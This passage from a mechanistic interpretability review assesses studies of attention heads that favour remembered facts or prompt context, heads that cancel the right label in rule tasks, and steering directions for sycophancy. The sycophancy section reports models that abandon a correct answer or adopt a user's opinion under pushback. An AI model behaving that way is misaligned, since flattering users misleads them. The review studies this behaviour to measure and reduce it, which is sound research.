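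This suggests that the pruned heads mostly supply a rival answer instead of suppressing recall in general. They could still suppress recall when the prompt contains a claim to copy. Testing that would require measuring the logit of the true answer relative to that of an unrelated answer, along with a random control.

### Whether one head can serve both sources

Li, Chen and Tong state in their abstract that influential heads contribute to memory and context at the same time. In their experiment on capitals, they removed four heads one at a time on two kinds of prompt. In all eight cases, one answer became more likely and the other less likely, whereas removing a head that supported both answers should make both less likely. The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that some heads switch roles between the two kinds of prompt. No head visibly supported both answers on the same prompt,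 but the test could miss one that did because the answers compete for probability.

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) also describes the result as heads switching roles. It concludes that intervening on a single head may not reliably steer a model towards either source.

A head that serves both sources is possible in principle, as Li, Chen and Tong proved with a small theoretical model. Their transformer has two layers with one head each, and it performs two tasks perfectly:

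- In the recall task, the prompt contains a subject such as "China, capital", and the model has to produce the associated fact.
- In the copying task, a trigger word appears twice, and the model has to repeat whatever followed it the first time.

The first head passes information about each token to the next position, which lets the second head find the token that followed the trigger. The second head can attend either to that token or to the subject of a fact, and it writes the corresponding answer. When a prompt contains both, the model recalls the fact if

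$$e^{C_2} C_4 > e^{C_1} C_3$$

and otherwise copies. $C_1$ and $C_3$ set how strongly the second head attends to the copied token and writes it, while $C_2$ and $C_4$ do the same for the fact. Li, Chen and Tong also showed that, in a simplified setting, ordinary training produces such a head.

Suppose the intact model copies rather than recalls when the two conflict. Removing the first head stops the copying, so the second head recalls the fact. Recall improves on conflicting prompts even though no component was writing against it. Removing the second head destroys both abilities. On separate prompts, the model already recalls every fact, so removing the first head cannot improve recall there. This network therefore has a conflict between recall and copying but no pair of mutually opposed sets.

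### A second look at the heads that favour facts

In 2025, Campregher and colleagues retested the findings of three other papers on competition between remembered facts and false statements. Their results are relevant to interpreting the pruning experiment on memory heads and context heads, although they did not repeat that experiment.

Researchers changed how strongly two heads in GPT-2 attended to the false word in the prompt. The intact model gave the true answer to 412 of 10,000 prompts. Cutting this attention to zero lowered the number of true answers to 65, and multiplying the attention by ten raised it to 5,274. Changing random heads in the same layers by up to a factor of ten left the model mostly repeating the false statement, so the effect was specific to the chosen heads.

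Much of the heads' apparent recall of facts could be copying from a different part of the prompt. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the true answer. With the attention multiplied by ten, the model answered correctly in 71% of those cases but only 23% of the others. The gap was smaller in the larger Pythia-6.9B. On prompts that did not contain the answer, strengthening the selected heads raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%.

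Campregher and colleagues also found two heads in Pythia-6.9B that favoured the false answer on some topics and the true answer on others. Averaged over all topics, the heads' direct contributions to the difference between the two answers' logits were 0.00 and 0.03, so a search based on averages would have missed them. The researchers measured these contributions by direct logit attribution, so the effects of ablating the heads could differ.

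### Writers and cancellers

Wang studied opposition within one behaviour, where some attention heads support the right label and others oppose it. The study covers three Pythia models and two families of rules. In the first family, the label depends on a comparison, such as whether two numbers add up to more than 7. In the second, it depends on whether the sum of two numbers is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

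To assign the roles, Wang used pairs of prompts with the same final question but different rules behind the labelled examples. If $R$ is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, each head's score is the average of

$$\frac{R_{\text{head restored}} - R_{\text{other rule}}}{R_{\text{original rule}} - R_{\text{other rule}}}$$

The numerator measures how far the readout moves when only one head's direct contribution comes from the prompt with the original rule. Heads with significant scores count as writers at +0.05 or above and as cancellers at −0.05 or below. The two groups cannot overlap because they are opposite ends of one scale.

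Wang then removed each group by zero ablation and tested the models on 500 new prompts per setting:

| Rules and model | Change in $R$: writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed | Accuracy: intact | Writers removed | Cancellers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% | 49.4% | 61.4% |
| Comparison, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% | 41.6% | 60.0% |
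| Comparison, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% | 53.6% | 65.4% |
| Divisibility, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% | 54.8% | 59.0% |
| Divisibility, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% | 31.2% | 58.2% |
| Divisibility, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% | 55.6% | 59.8% |

The signs are the same in all six settings, and they stayed the same on five further random splits of the prompts and when Wang replaced the heads' outputs with their averages. The joint effect was always within 0.09 nats of the sum of the separate effects, which explains how removing both groups from the smallest model could leave the readout unchanged.

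The accuracy gains of 2.4 to 6.8 points are harder to interpret because the two labels are probably not equally common. Two random numbers from 0 to 7 are equal only one time in eight, and their sum is rarely divisible by 7. If Wang drew the numbers and rules uniformly and always used the same letter for the same outcome, a model that gave the more common label every time would score about 61% on the comparison rules and 71% on the divisibility rules. Every intact model scored below that. Removing the cancellers could therefore have raised accuracy just by making the model choose the common label more often.

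Two other results fit this explanation. In the 1B model, removing the writers lowered accuracy on the divisibility rules to 31.2%, close to the 29% a model would get by always giving the *less* common label. When Wang replaced the writers' outputs with their averages, accuracy on the divisibility rules rose in all three models, in one case from 54.6% to 63.4%, although $R$ fell. This could happen if the models used the examples less and fell back on the common label.

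A preference for one letter probably does not explain everything. Wang selected heads whose contribution changed with the rule, and a constant preference would not change. Replacing the cancellers with their averages preserves any constant preference, and $R$ still rose by 0.09 to 0.29 nats. The results are therefore reasonable evidence that the cancellers oppose the right label, but weak evidence that removing them makes a model better at following rules. Reporting $R$ separately for questions with each label would resolve much of the uncertainty, as would a comparison with random sets of heads, which the study lacks.

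The effects on other tasks are mixed. When the smallest model had to name a country's capital, removing its cancellers also raised the right answer's logit, by 0.14 nats for the cancellers from one family of rules and 0.23 for those from the other family. On antonyms, the cancellers from the comparison rules support the right answer. Removing the divisibility-rule cancellers raised that answer's logit by only 0.03, which could be noise.

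The effects of the comparison cancellers on labelling and antonyms are in the directions expected from one-way opposition, but the loss on antonyms is more than five times the gain on the rules. There was no random control or neutral task, so the loss could reflect general damage from removing six heads at once.

### Two kinds of sycophancy

Some studies compare representations, the patterns of activity that go with a behaviour, instead of removing components. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examines two ways a model can give in when a user objects. In factual sycophancy, the model corrects a false claim and then accepts it. In opinion sycophancy, it takes a neutral position and then adopts the user's opinion.

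Baez and colleagues collected 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic responses from each of two models. They subtracted the average activity for the non-sycophantic responses from the average for the sycophantic ones to get a direction in the residual stream. They then added multiples of this direction while the model was writing, a method called steering, to see how much the rate of sycophancy would change.

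| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two directions | +0.84 | −0.11 |
| Largest change in factual sycophancy, own direction | 68 points | 22 points |
| Same, with the opinion direction | 64 points | 11 points |
| Largest change in opinion sycophancy, own direction | 80 points | 59 points |
| Same, with the factual direction | 82 points | 19 points |

The two directions are almost interchangeable in Gemma but nearly unrelated in Llama, where each works much better on its own kind of sycophancy. Classifiers that Baez and colleagues trained to recognise sycophancy from the models' activity showed the same pattern. In Gemma, a classifier trained on opinions did nearly as well on facts as one trained on facts, with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.98 respectively. In Llama, the AUCs were 0.70 and 0.91.

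The classifier results are weaker evidence than the steering results, because the labels could largely be predicted from the wording of the responses. On Gemma's responses about facts, a simple classifier given only the text reached an AUC of 0.97.

Baez and colleagues describe the effect of steering towards one kind of sycophancy on the other kind as weaker, not reversed. If the two kinds interfered strongly, steering towards one should have reduced the other. The results therefore don't show opposition, even in Llama, where the cosine between the two directions is close to zero. The separation did have a practical use in Llama. Steering with the two directions at separate strengths reduced factual sycophancy to 9% and opinion sycophancy to 7% without spoiling too many responses, compared with 11% and 14% for a single combined direction.

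The study also cannot show whether the two behaviours depend on different components. Two directions can be unrelated even when the same heads write both, as Pandey found for opinions and facts. Testing this would require crossed ablations, which Baez and colleagues did not run.

### Verdicts

None of these studies correlates signed effects on two behaviours across all components, so the table covers the other four questions.

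| Study | Crossed ablations | Independent readouts | Random control | Overlap compared with chance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fartale and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, equal in number | No; each head has one label | Double dissociation, based on few questions; no sign of opposition |
| Han and colleagues | Yes, between 46 tasks | Yes | Uses other domains' neurons | No; well above chance when calculated | Good evidence of separation between domains; little chance of detecting opposition |
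| *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* | Yes | No, nearly complements | Not for the removals | No | Control over which answer wins; mutual opposition not established |
| Li, Chen and Tong | Partly | Yes, for recall without a false statement | No | No | Large gains in recall only when a false answer competes; heads can switch roles |
| Campregher and colleagues | No, mostly strengthened heads | No | Yes, same layers | Not tested | Heads that suppress copying, including copying of true answers |
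| Wang | Yes, across tasks | Yes, across tasks | No | No; groups are two ends of one scale | Opposition within the rule task; one-way opposition to antonyms is possible but lacks a control |
| Baez and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Not tested | Shared representation in Gemma and distinct ones in Llama; no evidence of opposition |
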